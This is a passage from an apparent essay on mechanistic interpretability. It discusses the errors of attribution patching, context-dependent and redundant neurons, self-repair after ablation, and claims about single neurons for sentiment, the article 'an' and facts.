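The estimate is exact if *M* changes linearly between the two activations, but it can be far off in a saturated softmax. For example, if a patch removes the lead of 6 that "Dallas" has in the attention head's scores, the weight on "Dallas" falls by 0.50, from 0.998 to 0.5. The estimated fall is only 0.015, because the slope at the starting point is 0.0025. A researcher who trusted the estimate would dismiss a part even though patching it halves the head's attention to "Dallas". The estimate can also be too large. If we start with equal scores, where the slope is 0.25, and raise the lead to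 6, the estimated increase in the weight is 1.5, even though no weight can exceed 1.

*AtP* (2024) reports many such misses in real models, especially among the parts that set attention scores. It greatly reduces their number by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

Overestimates also occur in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between parts of a model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit suggested that they were about twice as large as they should have been. Such rough scores can still be useful for finding candidates, as the paper's title indicates, but they are weak evidence of how much any single candidate matters.

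We can improve the estimate by adding ½*h*(*a′* − *a*)², where the curvature *h* measures how quickly the gradient changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) identifies this term as the main part of the error and derives a limit on the error that remains after the correction. The limit held for 82% of the combinations of component and prompt in GPT-2 and for 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The correction helps less when the change is large and the softmax is badly saturated. In the example where the patch removes a lead of 6, the correction raises the estimated fall only from 0.015 to 0.059, while the true fall is 0.50.

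First-order estimates also leave out interactions, because the estimate for two changes is the sum of the separate estimates. In the network from the previous section that multiplies A by B, the estimated drop in output from removing either neuron alone is 1, which is correct. The estimated drop from removing both is 2, but the true drop is 1.

### Neurons with different response curves

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how large these departures can be in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. Their "neurons" are single entries in the outputs of attention heads, not MLP neurons, but each can also be changed separately. They wanted Llama 3.2 3B to translate English words into French without worked examples in the prompt. For each neuron, they calculated how much its average activation rises when the prompt includes ten examples, then added a multiple of that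 difference to the neuron's activation.

Ernst and colleagues first ranked the neurons by a first-order estimate of their benefit, using a gradient they had modified to make it more reliable. They then measured the real effects of a sample of the 16 highest-ranked neurons. Some of these neurons lowered the logit of the correct word. For the others, the logit did not rise in proportion to the strength of the intervention, and the best strength varied a lot from neuron to neuron. When they changed two neurons in different layers together, the neurons interacted. In their July 2026 summary, they describe the effects as "substantial, neuron-specific" and nonlinear.

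This matters when looking for a set of neurons that works. Ernst and colleagues chose 64 neurons by first-order estimate and applied them all at the same strength. Across six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, Llama's average accuracy was 66%. It rose to 89% with an iterative method that recalculates the effects as it changes the set and gives each neuron its own strength. The same method raised accuracy from 53% to 87% in Qwen3 8B and from 72% to 86% in Gemma 3 4B. Because it changes both the choice of neurons and their strengths, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from handling interactions. But the neurons with the highest estimates were clearly not the best set of 64.

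### The neuron that makes a model choose 17

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied the effect of one neuron in much more detail. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, to pick a number from a range. Every number is a correct answer, so the experiment measures only which numbers the model tends to pick. When the range is 1 to 30, it usually picks 17.

When the range was 1 to 40, setting neuron 8172 in layer 29 to zero raised the share of "17" in the model's replies from 0.02 to 0.77, measured on 16 new wordings of the request with 32 sampled replies each. Zeroing one selected neuron in each of two related Qwen models raised the share from 0.00 to 0.69 and from 0.15 to 0.95. As a control, the researchers zeroed 100 random neurons with output vectors of the same length in each model, and none raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. This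 control is weaker than it looks, because how much a neuron adds to the network's internal state also depends on its activation, and the random neurons may have been adding very little before they were zeroed.

Zeroing neuron 8172 had opposite effects on the two ranges, so it would be wrong to conclude that the neuron simply suppresses 17. With a range of 1 to 40, zeroing it raised the log-odds of 17 against 15 on all twelve wordings in one comparison, by a median of 1.46. With a range of 1 to 30, zeroing it lowered them on all twelve, by a median of 1.47. The neuron's activation and the text before the answer also differed between the ranges, so we can't attribute the reversal to later layers alone.

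Huang and Liu think that when the range is 1 to 40, the neuron favours answers that begin with 2 or 3. Zeroing it lets the digit 1 win, and the rest of the network then supplies the 7. On this reading, the neuron need not represent 17 at all. They examined two wordings on which zeroing changed the answer from 23 to 17. The loss of the neuron's own write made up only about 7% of the shift from a first digit of 2 to a first digit of 1, while changes in the outputs of the last four MLP layers made up about 87%. (These are shares of a sum. The researchers did not block each layer separately.)

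They also measured how small changes in the neuron's activation affect the nine possible first digits. This gives nine numbers for each range, and the cosine between two such lists measures how closely their directions match (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles). For direct effects, the average cosine between seven ranges was above 0.99 in all three models. For full effects, which include the responses of later layers, it was 0.66 in Qwen3-4B and 0.53 and 0.78 in the other two. So the neuron's direct effect on the digits has nearly the same direction in every range, and the later layers make its full effect vary.

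Later MLP layers account for much of the difference. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of these layers fixed, the difference between ranges shrank by 60% to 85%, depending on the model. When they compared ordinary requests with requests to give every number an equal chance, the same intervention removed at least 95% of the squared difference. Blocking only ten selected late neurons removed at most 20% of the difference between ranges, so apparently no small group of neurons could explain why the effect changed.

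The researchers examined one prompt in detail, "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Raising the neuron's activation from −9.86 to −8.04 changed the answer from 17 to 15. Both answers begin with 1, and the researchers had stopped intervening before the model generated the second digit. The change still affected that digit because attention heads could read altered information stored at the earlier position.

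The researchers then tried to undo part of this influence by replacing either the output of one attention head in layer 33 or the outputs of the other 31 heads in that layer. The two replacements made almost the same direct contribution to the log-odds of 7 against 5, at 0.022 and 0.023, but their final effects were 0.153 and 0.034. When the researchers held the MLP outputs of the last two layers fixed, the gap between the final effects fell from 0.119 to 0.0025. A researcher who measured only direct effects would have judged the two replacements about equally important.

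On a second prompt, even the direction in which a layer changed the effect depended on another layer. When layer 35's MLP was free to respond, letting layer 34's MLP respond as well increased the effect of replacing the 31 heads by 0.011. When layer 35's output was fixed, it reduced that effect by 0.012. We therefore can't say whether layer 34 strengthens or weakens the effect without saying what layer 35 is doing. (Huang and Liu calculated these figures from stored activations instead of running the model again.)

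The study has serious limits. The researchers picked neuron 8172 from twenty candidates because zeroing it raised the probability of 17 the most for the range 1 to 40, so the result of 0.77 comes from new wordings with the same range. No model met all the criteria they had set for the original validation, and zeroing the neuron in Qwen3-4B also changed the answer for the range 1 to 20 from 13 to 5, when it should have stayed the same. In two larger models, the search found no single neuron that met their criterion.

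The intervention changed the preferred answer on only one of the 18 prompts, the one on which 17 became 15. The two leading answers on that prompt were nearly tied, with log-odds of 0.39 between 17 and 15, against a median of about 20 across the 18 prompts. The researchers later wrote twelve new wordings, but only one met their conditions, which included an unedited answer of 17. On that wording, fixing the later MLP outputs reduced the gap between the two replacements from 0.147 to 0.010, and the answer stayed at 17 throughout.

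The neuron also explains little about why the model's choices differ between prompts in normal use. When the researchers replaced its activation on an ordinary request with its activation on a request for equal chances, or the reverse, Qwen3-4B's answers moved on average only about 1% of the way towards those for the other request. In a similar comparison, replacing the whole stream at layer 29 moved them 42% of the way, while replacing the neuron alone moved them slightly in the wrong direction. Intervening on neuron 8172 is a good way to change the model's choice, but most of the normal difference between these requests must lie elsewhere in the network.

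### Can a part have different functions in different contexts?

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain areas. The philosopher Daniel Burnston set out a view called contextualism in two 2016 papers and summarised it in an essay for the cognitive science site iCog. He accepts that distinct parts of the brain have distinct functions, but holds that what a part does depends on what else is happening inside and outside the organism. He contrasts this with absolutism, the view that each area must have exactly one function.

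Burnston's main example is area MT in the visual cortex, which textbooks describe as representing motion. Over 93% of its cells also represent roughly how far away an object is, and many do so even when the object is still. Most also represent finer depth, such as the tilt of a surface. Burnston would therefore describe MT by listing each function with the contexts in which MT performs it. He leaves the list open to revision, because research on new contexts has already changed it.

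Critics worry that listing an area's functions in different contexts explains too little. If researchers can add a function whenever the area does something unexpected, the list will fit any result, and they can't use it to predict what the area will do in a new context. At a philosophy of science symposium in 2024, Mace added that contextualists lack a satisfying account of how to ascribe these functions.

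Burnston replies that a generalisation can be useful without being universal. MT represents motion for moving dots, moving bars and many other patterns, so "MT represents motion" still holds in many contexts. Researchers studying a new context should start from the hypothesis that the area does one of the things it is known to do. They may confirm this, find that the area plays no part, or discover a new function. The list also still distinguishes between areas. Like MT, the visual area V4 represents colour and fine depth, but it does so in different contexts.

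He also argues that absolutists can't do better with a more general description, such as the computation that an area performs on whatever information it receives. Any description general enough to cover everything MT does also applies to virtually every other area, so it doesn't tell us what is special about MT. This argument doesn't apply to every artificial neuron. Sometimes a function seems to change with context only because we have described it badly. For example, "lowers the model's confidence" describes an entropy neuron whether "Austin" or "Texas" is ahead, and it isn't true of most other neurons.

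*Context and Neural Function* takes a position between the two sides by separating what a part can do from what it does on a given occasion. A part may be able to perform several functions but perform only one, or none, in a particular context. This fits neuron 8172 fairly well, since its direct effect on the digits is nearly constant while its final effect varies. The comparison with MT is looser, because Burnston's evidence is mainly about what the area responds to, while the results for neuron 8172 are about what happens after it responds.

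I think Burnston's reply works for neurons only if researchers can identify the context before they measure the effect. They can do this for "when the range is 1 to 40", but not for "when the neuron happens to favour 17". Within a context specified in advance, predictions can be quite reliable. Huang and Liu recorded beforehand which way 36 changes to neuron 8172 would move the log-odds of 17 against 23, on 18 wordings that all used the range 1 to 30. They were right 34 times, and the other two effects were too small to count either way.

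## Redundancy and compensation when neurons are removed

A neuron's effect can depend so heavily on the rest of the network that removing the neuron leaves the output unchanged, even on a prompt where it was contributing to the answer. One possible reason is redundancy, in which other parts of the network were already making the same contribution and continue to make it. Another is self-repair, in which later parts change their output after the removal and compensate for the loss.

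The table shows four ways that removing part A can leave the log-odds of "Austin" unchanged. The numbers are invented contributions to the log-odds.

| Situation | A adds | B adds while A is there | B adds once A is gone | Total before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is irrelevant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| A and B are redundant, and a later part caps the total at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
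| B is a backup for A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| B erases what A adds | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Ablating only A gives a null result in every case, so it can't show whether A was doing anything. Ablating B, both alone and together with A, narrows the possibilities. If A is irrelevant, removing B alone lowers the total by 2. If B erases A, removing B raises the total from 0 to 2. Redundancy and backup still give the same results, because in both cases removing either part alone changes nothing and removing both lowers the total by 2. They differ in whether B was already active before the removal.

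### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found three heads that copy the right name to the output and called them name movers. To check for other heads that did the same, they mean-ablated all three at once, and the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%.

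"Interpretability in the Wild" ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output, and found that others had replaced them. It called the eight strongest backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers. Two had attended equally to both names, and the other two had tended to copy the wrong name, "John". Their behaviour in the intact model would have given little reason to expect all eight to help.

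Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout can't be the whole explanation, because their model was trained without it and still compensated for ablated layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. After each ablation, they compared every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with its direct effect in the intact model.

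In the examples studied, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which is known as the Hydra effect. The late MLP layers that normally lower the favoured token's logit also lowered it less. When a layer in the middle of the network was removed, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, so it resembles the erasure case in the table more than the backup case.

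The more a layer contributed directly, the more the later layers compensated for its removal. Ablation therefore understated the importance of the largest direct contributions, which researchers would most want to find. It could still detect part of their effect, since the compensation was usually incomplete.

### Where the repair comes from

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B, a small model. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In several families of models, later parts of the model partly compensated for the loss of many late heads. The amount of compensation varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the model favoured the right token more strongly without the head.

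Some of the repair came from the final rescaling. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and the smaller divisor enlarges what remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, and the head directly contributes 0.5 of it. If the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%, removing the head lowers the logit to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

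On average, the rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because the ratios are so noisy. The rescaling also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation shrank the divisor on every token they examined, while resampling did so on about 91%. Part of the measured self-repair may therefore be a by-product of the ablation.

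Another part of the compensation came from neurons that normally erase some of what the attention head adds, but stop when the head is removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, the neurons responsible changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

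Attention heads can oppose each other in the same way. In the task with Mary and John, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally suppress the name and suppress it less once the name movers are gone. The backup heads work by a different mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks both responses in Pythia-410M as ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text are removed one by one. The backup response grew, while the suppression shrank and had almost disappeared by the tenth removal. Repair through reduced suppression is therefore limited, because a head that has stopped suppressing the name can't compensate any further this way.

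### Was the compensation there all along?

The term "self-repair" suggests a response to damage. Two studies from autumn 2026 give reasons to doubt this. One of them, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), examined runs with nothing removed. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and the reversal was larger when the earlier layer's output was stronger. Removing a layer's output in such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's reversal of it. But the study found no such pattern in GPT-2, which is where the backup heads are, so this can't explain every case.

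In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the "core", that accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved the core's activation in steps, rather than just removing the core, from its value on one statement to its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step, they measured how much 81 later parts, such as single neurons, contributed to the verdict.

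Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of these parts followed roughly straight lines. Emergency backups that switch on when the signal fails would instead stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 parts, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two settings in between, with a median error of 9% of each part's range. The researchers conclude that these parts oppose the core all the time, and that an ablation only releases this opposition.

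A straight line doesn't quite establish this. It rules out a sudden switch, but a part that adds nothing at full signal and steadily more as the signal weakens would also produce a straight line. That part would be a backup in the table's sense, and some parts in the study had no effect on the verdict in the intact model. The study also covers only one kind of question and one answer position, apart from a check on the heads in GPT-2 Small. In that check, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven worked against the signal.

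Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the part of this study that checked for it, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated. The two figures needn't conflict, because setting a neuron to the value it takes on another statement may not reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas deleting a head's output usually does.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study how to detect backups. They prove that a fully inactive backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on those measurements from the intact model can distinguish the two. They therefore ablate each head with and without the name movers in place, and look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect when the name movers are absent.

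In Gong and colleagues' version of the experiment on GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers lowered the log-odds of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best score from the intact model and 50% for chance. When they instead removed three other heads that caused similar damage, the rate fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

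Whether self-repair is a reaction to damage or a standing opposition may matter less than it seems. Each later part computes a fixed function of its input, so it responds to an ablation only through the change in that input, and its weights already determine the response. Ahmad and colleagues could roughly predict how strongly parts respond to the core by comparing what the core writes with what each part reads. But to explain what produced the answer on an ordinary prompt, a researcher still needs to know whether a part was contributing, opposing or inactive.

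### Six neurons for words after "an"

Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and whole layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, first looked for neurons that regularly mattered together and then asked what they did, whereas most researchers choose a behaviour and look for the neurons behind it.

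The researchers ran the model on ten million text excerpts and multiplied each neuron's activation at the last position by its gradient. This product is the first-order estimate described in the previous section. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, each of which scored highly on more than a fifth of the excerpts.

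Each group was then tested on new text by setting neurons to zero at the last position, within some or all of the layers that contain the group, and measuring the KL divergence from the model's original prediction. One group contains six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, that after "an" favour words starting with a vowel. (They don't produce the word "an" itself, unlike a much-discussed neuron in GPT-2.) The last column gives this group's results on 8,000 prompts ending in "an".

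| Test | MLP neurons removed in the chosen layers | KL needed to pass | Median KL for the "an" group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity of the group | Only the group | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Sufficiency of the group | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |
| Necessity of the layers | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |

The third test guards against trivial sufficiency. If the chosen layers hardly affect the prediction, any group in them would appear sufficient, because removing everything else in those layers would do no harm.

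For the "an" group, the sufficiency test kept only six neurons and four always-on neurons out of 86,016, and the prediction barely changed. Removing the six changed the predicted next word after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. The group also seems quite specific, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an". The group wasn't necessary for some prompts, including set phrases such as "to give you an example".

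The ten neurons were "sufficient" only in a narrow sense. They could stand in for the MLPs of six layers at one position while the attention heads and the MLPs in all other layers kept working. The result does not show that ten neurons can choose the next word by themselves.

### Any one of them can go

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. Before removing any of the six, they had ablated the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the four always-on ones.

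| Members of the group that remain | Mean KL |
| --- | --- |
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 11888 (layer 14) and 3846 (layer 5) | 0.07 |
| 3846 and 14182 (layer 12) | About 0.2 |
| All except 11888 and 3846 | 0.65 |
| Only 11888 | 0.68 |
| All except 11888, 3846 and 14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Keeping only neuron 11888 prevents about 86% of the damage that removing all six would cause. This is more than any other neuron prevents on its own, but it doesn't meet the study's standard for sufficiency. Yet the other five do almost as well without it. Which neurons remain matters more than how many. Neurons 3846 and 14182 together preserve the prediction better than the four neurons left after removing 11888 and 3846.

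The researchers call this "redundant voting". It could also involve self-repair, in which later members of the group change their activations when an earlier one is removed. But that can't happen when neuron 11888 is removed, because it is in the last of the six layers and the other five are computed before it. They must already have been contributing enough in the intact group, although layers after the fourteenth may also have helped compensate for the loss. For neuron 3846, in layer 5, the KL values can't distinguish between the two explanations.

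The measure can also make neurons look redundant. Suppose that the log-odds of a vowel-initial word start at −5 and that each of six neurons adds 2, for a total of 7. Removing one neuron lowers the log-odds to 5 and gives a KL of only 0.004, because the word's probability is still close to 1. Removing three gives about 0.31, and removing all six gives about 5. These hypothetical neurons don't interact on the log-odds scale, but they produce the same general pattern as the real ones. The experiment shows that the model can lose any one neuron and still make nearly the same prediction. It doesn't show that the lost neuron had a small effect on the log-odds, or that anything replaced it.

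Removing one neuron from the reduced network is also a different experiment from removing it from the intact model, where thousands of other neurons in the same layers are active and might compensate for the loss or make it worse. On the 8,000 prompts, median KL was higher when only the six neurons were removed (4.99) than when nearly everything else in their layers was removed too (3.15). So the remaining neurons did not, on the whole, compensate for the loss.

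By contrast, another group depends heavily on one of its members. Its seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as repeating "Delta" after a passage about malware disguised as Delta.exe. Removing just neuron 6134 in layer 23 raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37, again with the layers' other MLP neurons already ablated. Both groups pass the same three tests, so passing them does not show whether any particular member is necessary. Compared with the two-neuron example, the "an" group behaves more like the maximum and the copying group more like the product.

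### How much of the model do such groups explain?

With groups of at most 128 neurons, at least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts, including prompts where the group accounts for the MLP of only one layer. The figure falls to 8.7% if a single group must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve.

As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between groups, keeping each neuron in its own layer and each group the same size. In this smaller-scale comparison, which used one million excerpts to find groups, the shuffled groups passed for about 3% of prompts and the real groups for 9.94%. The real groups do much better than chance, but 3% is high for groups with no meaningful membership. With thousands of groups to try, some will pass by luck, and others may pass because they contain one very strong neuron.

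The rest of the model may also use small groups that the search missed in the remaining 90% of prompts. The search covered only the last position, so it missed any group whose members work at different positions, as might happen when a model reads two numbers and then adds them. At each level of detail, the algorithm also put every neuron in only one group, so a neuron that serves several behaviours could be separated from some of the neurons it works with. Frequent behaviours are also easier to find. Common phrases such as "each other" make up 42% of the groups that the team classified, though a language model assigned those labels and some may be wrong.

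### Does a replaceable neuron deserve credit?

A behaviour is overdetermined when more than one set of causes is enough to produce it. The choice of a vowel-initial word after "an" is overdetermined in the reduced network, so it isn't obvious how much of that behaviour to attribute to neuron 11888.

The simplest rule gives a part no credit if removing it does not reduce performance. This is sensible for deleting neurons to make a model smaller, but it fails as a rule about causes, as it did for the maximum of two neurons. The rule would give none of the six neurons any credit, although the prediction depends on them as a group.

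Crediting only the group, as seemed best for the two bullets in Mackie's firing squad, hides real differences between its members, since neuron 11888 does far more on its own than the others do. It also allows irrelevant neurons to share the credit, because if we added one to the six, the enlarged group would pass the tests just as easily.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the part responsible for a behaviour is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate after its removal. They suggest using Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality to answer this. Roughly, the theory lets us hold some parts at the values they actually had and then ask whether the result depends on the part in question. If we hold the backup heads at their original outputs, removing the name movers should reduce performance much more. Gong and colleagues ran this test on the heads their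 method had picked out, and the log-odds fell sharply. The name movers are therefore responsible for the behaviour on an ordinary prompt, even though the model can perform the task without them.

Holding the other parts fixed doesn't help with redundancy, because the other five "an" neurons were already active. In this case, under the theory, a part belongs to a cause if it is in a smallest set of parts that would change the result if they all changed together. The study's standard for disruption is a KL of 0.7. Removing the most damaging pair gives 0.65, so reaching the standard takes three neurons, such as 11888, 3846 and 14182. With a standard of 0.6, the pair would have been enough, and 14182 would have dropped out of that set. Which neurons count as part of a cause therefore depends partly on a chosen threshold, as necessity did in the two-neuron example.

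The three common measures give different verdicts because they answer different questions.

| Measure | Question it answers | Where it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing one part | Can the rest of the network manage without it? | Redundant and repaired parts look irrelevant |
| Removing a group | Does the behaviour depend on something in the group? | Every member seems to matter, including free riders |
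| Direct effect | What does the part itself add to the output in the intact run? | It misses work done through later layers and counts contributions that later layers erase |

Direct effect is the best of the three methods for the name movers, because they write the name straight to the output and backups can't hide that. It would probably work poorly for the "an" neurons, which are in layers 2 to 14 of a 32-layer model, so much of their influence may pass through later layers. Removing all six shows that they matter together, but only testing smaller combinations shows which can replace which.

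On that evidence, neuron 11888 deserves credit as a strong but replaceable member of a group that the model needs for most phrases with "an". A fuller claim would require repeating the tests in the intact model and recording what the other members do after each removal. For larger groups, testing every combination is impractical even in the reduced network. The group that Shilov and colleagues found for multiplication has 42 neurons, which gives about 4.4 trillion combinations of neurons to keep or remove.

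## Single neurons credited with a behaviour

Neuron 11888 fits the unit-level account poorly, because the rest of its group can do what it does. The account better fits neurons that seem to control a behaviour more or less alone, which researchers have reported since at least 2017. Most of these reports rest on evidence either that the neuron's activation closely tracks something or that changing the activation changes what the network does.

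### The sentiment neuron

In one famous case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design, to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. Training used no sentiment labels, but one of the network's 4,096 units separated favourable reviews from hostile ones. A classifier that used only this unit labelled 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, against 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text, it wrote correspondingly positive or negative reviews.

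The sentiment unit is therefore sufficient for detecting sentiment in the network's state, but it isn't necessary. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a classifier did almost as well without the unit, and sometimes better. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units also beat one using only the sentiment unit.

However, this reanalysis examined a classifier that researchers attached to the network, so it isn't evidence of what the network itself uses when it writes. The only evidence of that comes from the experiment that held the unit at a chosen value, which shows that the unit *can* set the tone of a review. To find out whether the network needs the unit to set the tone, a researcher would have to ablate the unit during writing and check whether the reviews lose their consistent tone.

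### Selectivity and importance

Researchers usually notice a neuron because it is selective, meaning that it responds much more to one kind of input than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more in image classifiers. For each unit, they compared its mean activation on its favourite class, μ(best), with its mean activation on all the other classes, μ(rest):

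selectivity = (μ(best) − μ(rest)) / (μ(best) + μ(rest))

A unit whose average activation is 0.9 on pictures of dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, while a unit with the same average on every class has a selectivity of 0. Morcos and colleagues ablated units and found that selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's accuracy fell.

However, overall accuracy is a bad measure of what a specialised unit does. Suppose a test has 1,000 equally common classes, and removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of them by 10 percentage points. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.01 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by 0.1 points would look ten times as important, although it isn't crucial for any class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that selectivity does not predict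 the loss in overall accuracy. But they found that removing a single unit could severely reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity was a good predictor of this reduction.

Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes, describes a case in which removing one unit that responds to snow lowered a network's accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. That is a large effect for one unit, but the network still recognises most of the ski resorts it recognised before, so the unit is not necessary for the class.

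Selectivity can also mislead if researchers judge it from the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs that activate it more weakly are often very different. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0.5 on half of the rest. If its effect is proportional to its activation, the strong activation contributes 10 and the weak ones contribute about 2,500 in total, so a label based on the strongest example would describe about 0.4% of the neuron's effect.

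### A neuron for "an"

English uses "an" before a vowel sound, but a model that produces one token at a time has to choose the article before it produces the noun. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* (2023) traces this choice to one neuron in GPT-2 Large.

The prompt was about someone who picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree and picks something there. GPT-2 Large assigned "an" a probability of 64% as the next word. When the researchers changed "apple" to "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an". They then ran the lemon prompt repeatedly, each time setting one neuron in layer 31 to the activation it had on the apple prompt. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference in log-odds between the two prompts. Restoring the layer's whole MLP recovered 49%, so its other neurons had no net effect.

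The neuron has a large effect on this pair of prompts, and there is some evidence that it does the same elsewhere. Its output vector lines up with the vector for "an" much better than any other neuron's does. When the researchers ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" was the top prediction more often when the neuron was more active, and always at the highest activations. A neuron that only detected an upcoming "an" would show the same correlation, but there would be no reason to expect its output vector to line up with the vector for "an".

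The neuron is also specific, in that the other tokens it strongly promotes are mostly variants of the same word, such as "An" with a capital. Not every neuron found by this kind of search is as specific. One that the researchers chose for "though" also promoted "however".

The evidence that neuron 892 is necessary is much weaker, because the main experiment adds the neuron's activity to the lemon prompt but does not remove it from the apple prompt. Several other neurons have output vectors that point towards "an", and the researchers suggest that the model may use those on other prompts. Suitable prompts were also hard to find, as GPT-2 Large made "an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times in the 10 million tokens, although the word occurred 12,000 times. We therefore know that the neuron can make much of the difference between "a" and "an", but not how often the model would fail to produce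 "an" without it.

### Neurons for facts

Factual recall is the most disputed case. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. For each fact, they looked for neurons that mattered to the model's answer across several paraphrases, which they called knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by roughly 30% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about as much.

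A 30% fall can take a probability from 0.60 to 0.42, which may well leave the right answer as the most probable one. The result is therefore evidence that those neurons contribute to the answer, but it doesn't establish that they store the fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea of storage more directly by showing that the same editing methods can also change how a model handles certain points of grammar. If the methods pick out neurons for grammar as readily as neurons for facts, finding such neurons is no evidence of a special store of knowledge. The researchers concluded that the thesis is at best an oversimplification. Their objection doesn't cast doubt on the measured effects, since a neuron can affect an answer without storing the fact.

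In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that stand for a person, place or thing, regardless of which fact about it the prompt concerns. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

They started with 200 popular entities, such as Barack Obama, Paris and *Toy Story*, and ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they expressed each neuron's activation as *z*, the number of standard deviations from its average on 399 generic prompts. They then gave each neuron a score:

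score = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

The neuron with the highest score became the candidate for that entity. The score is higher for neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. For 99% of the entities, the candidate was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

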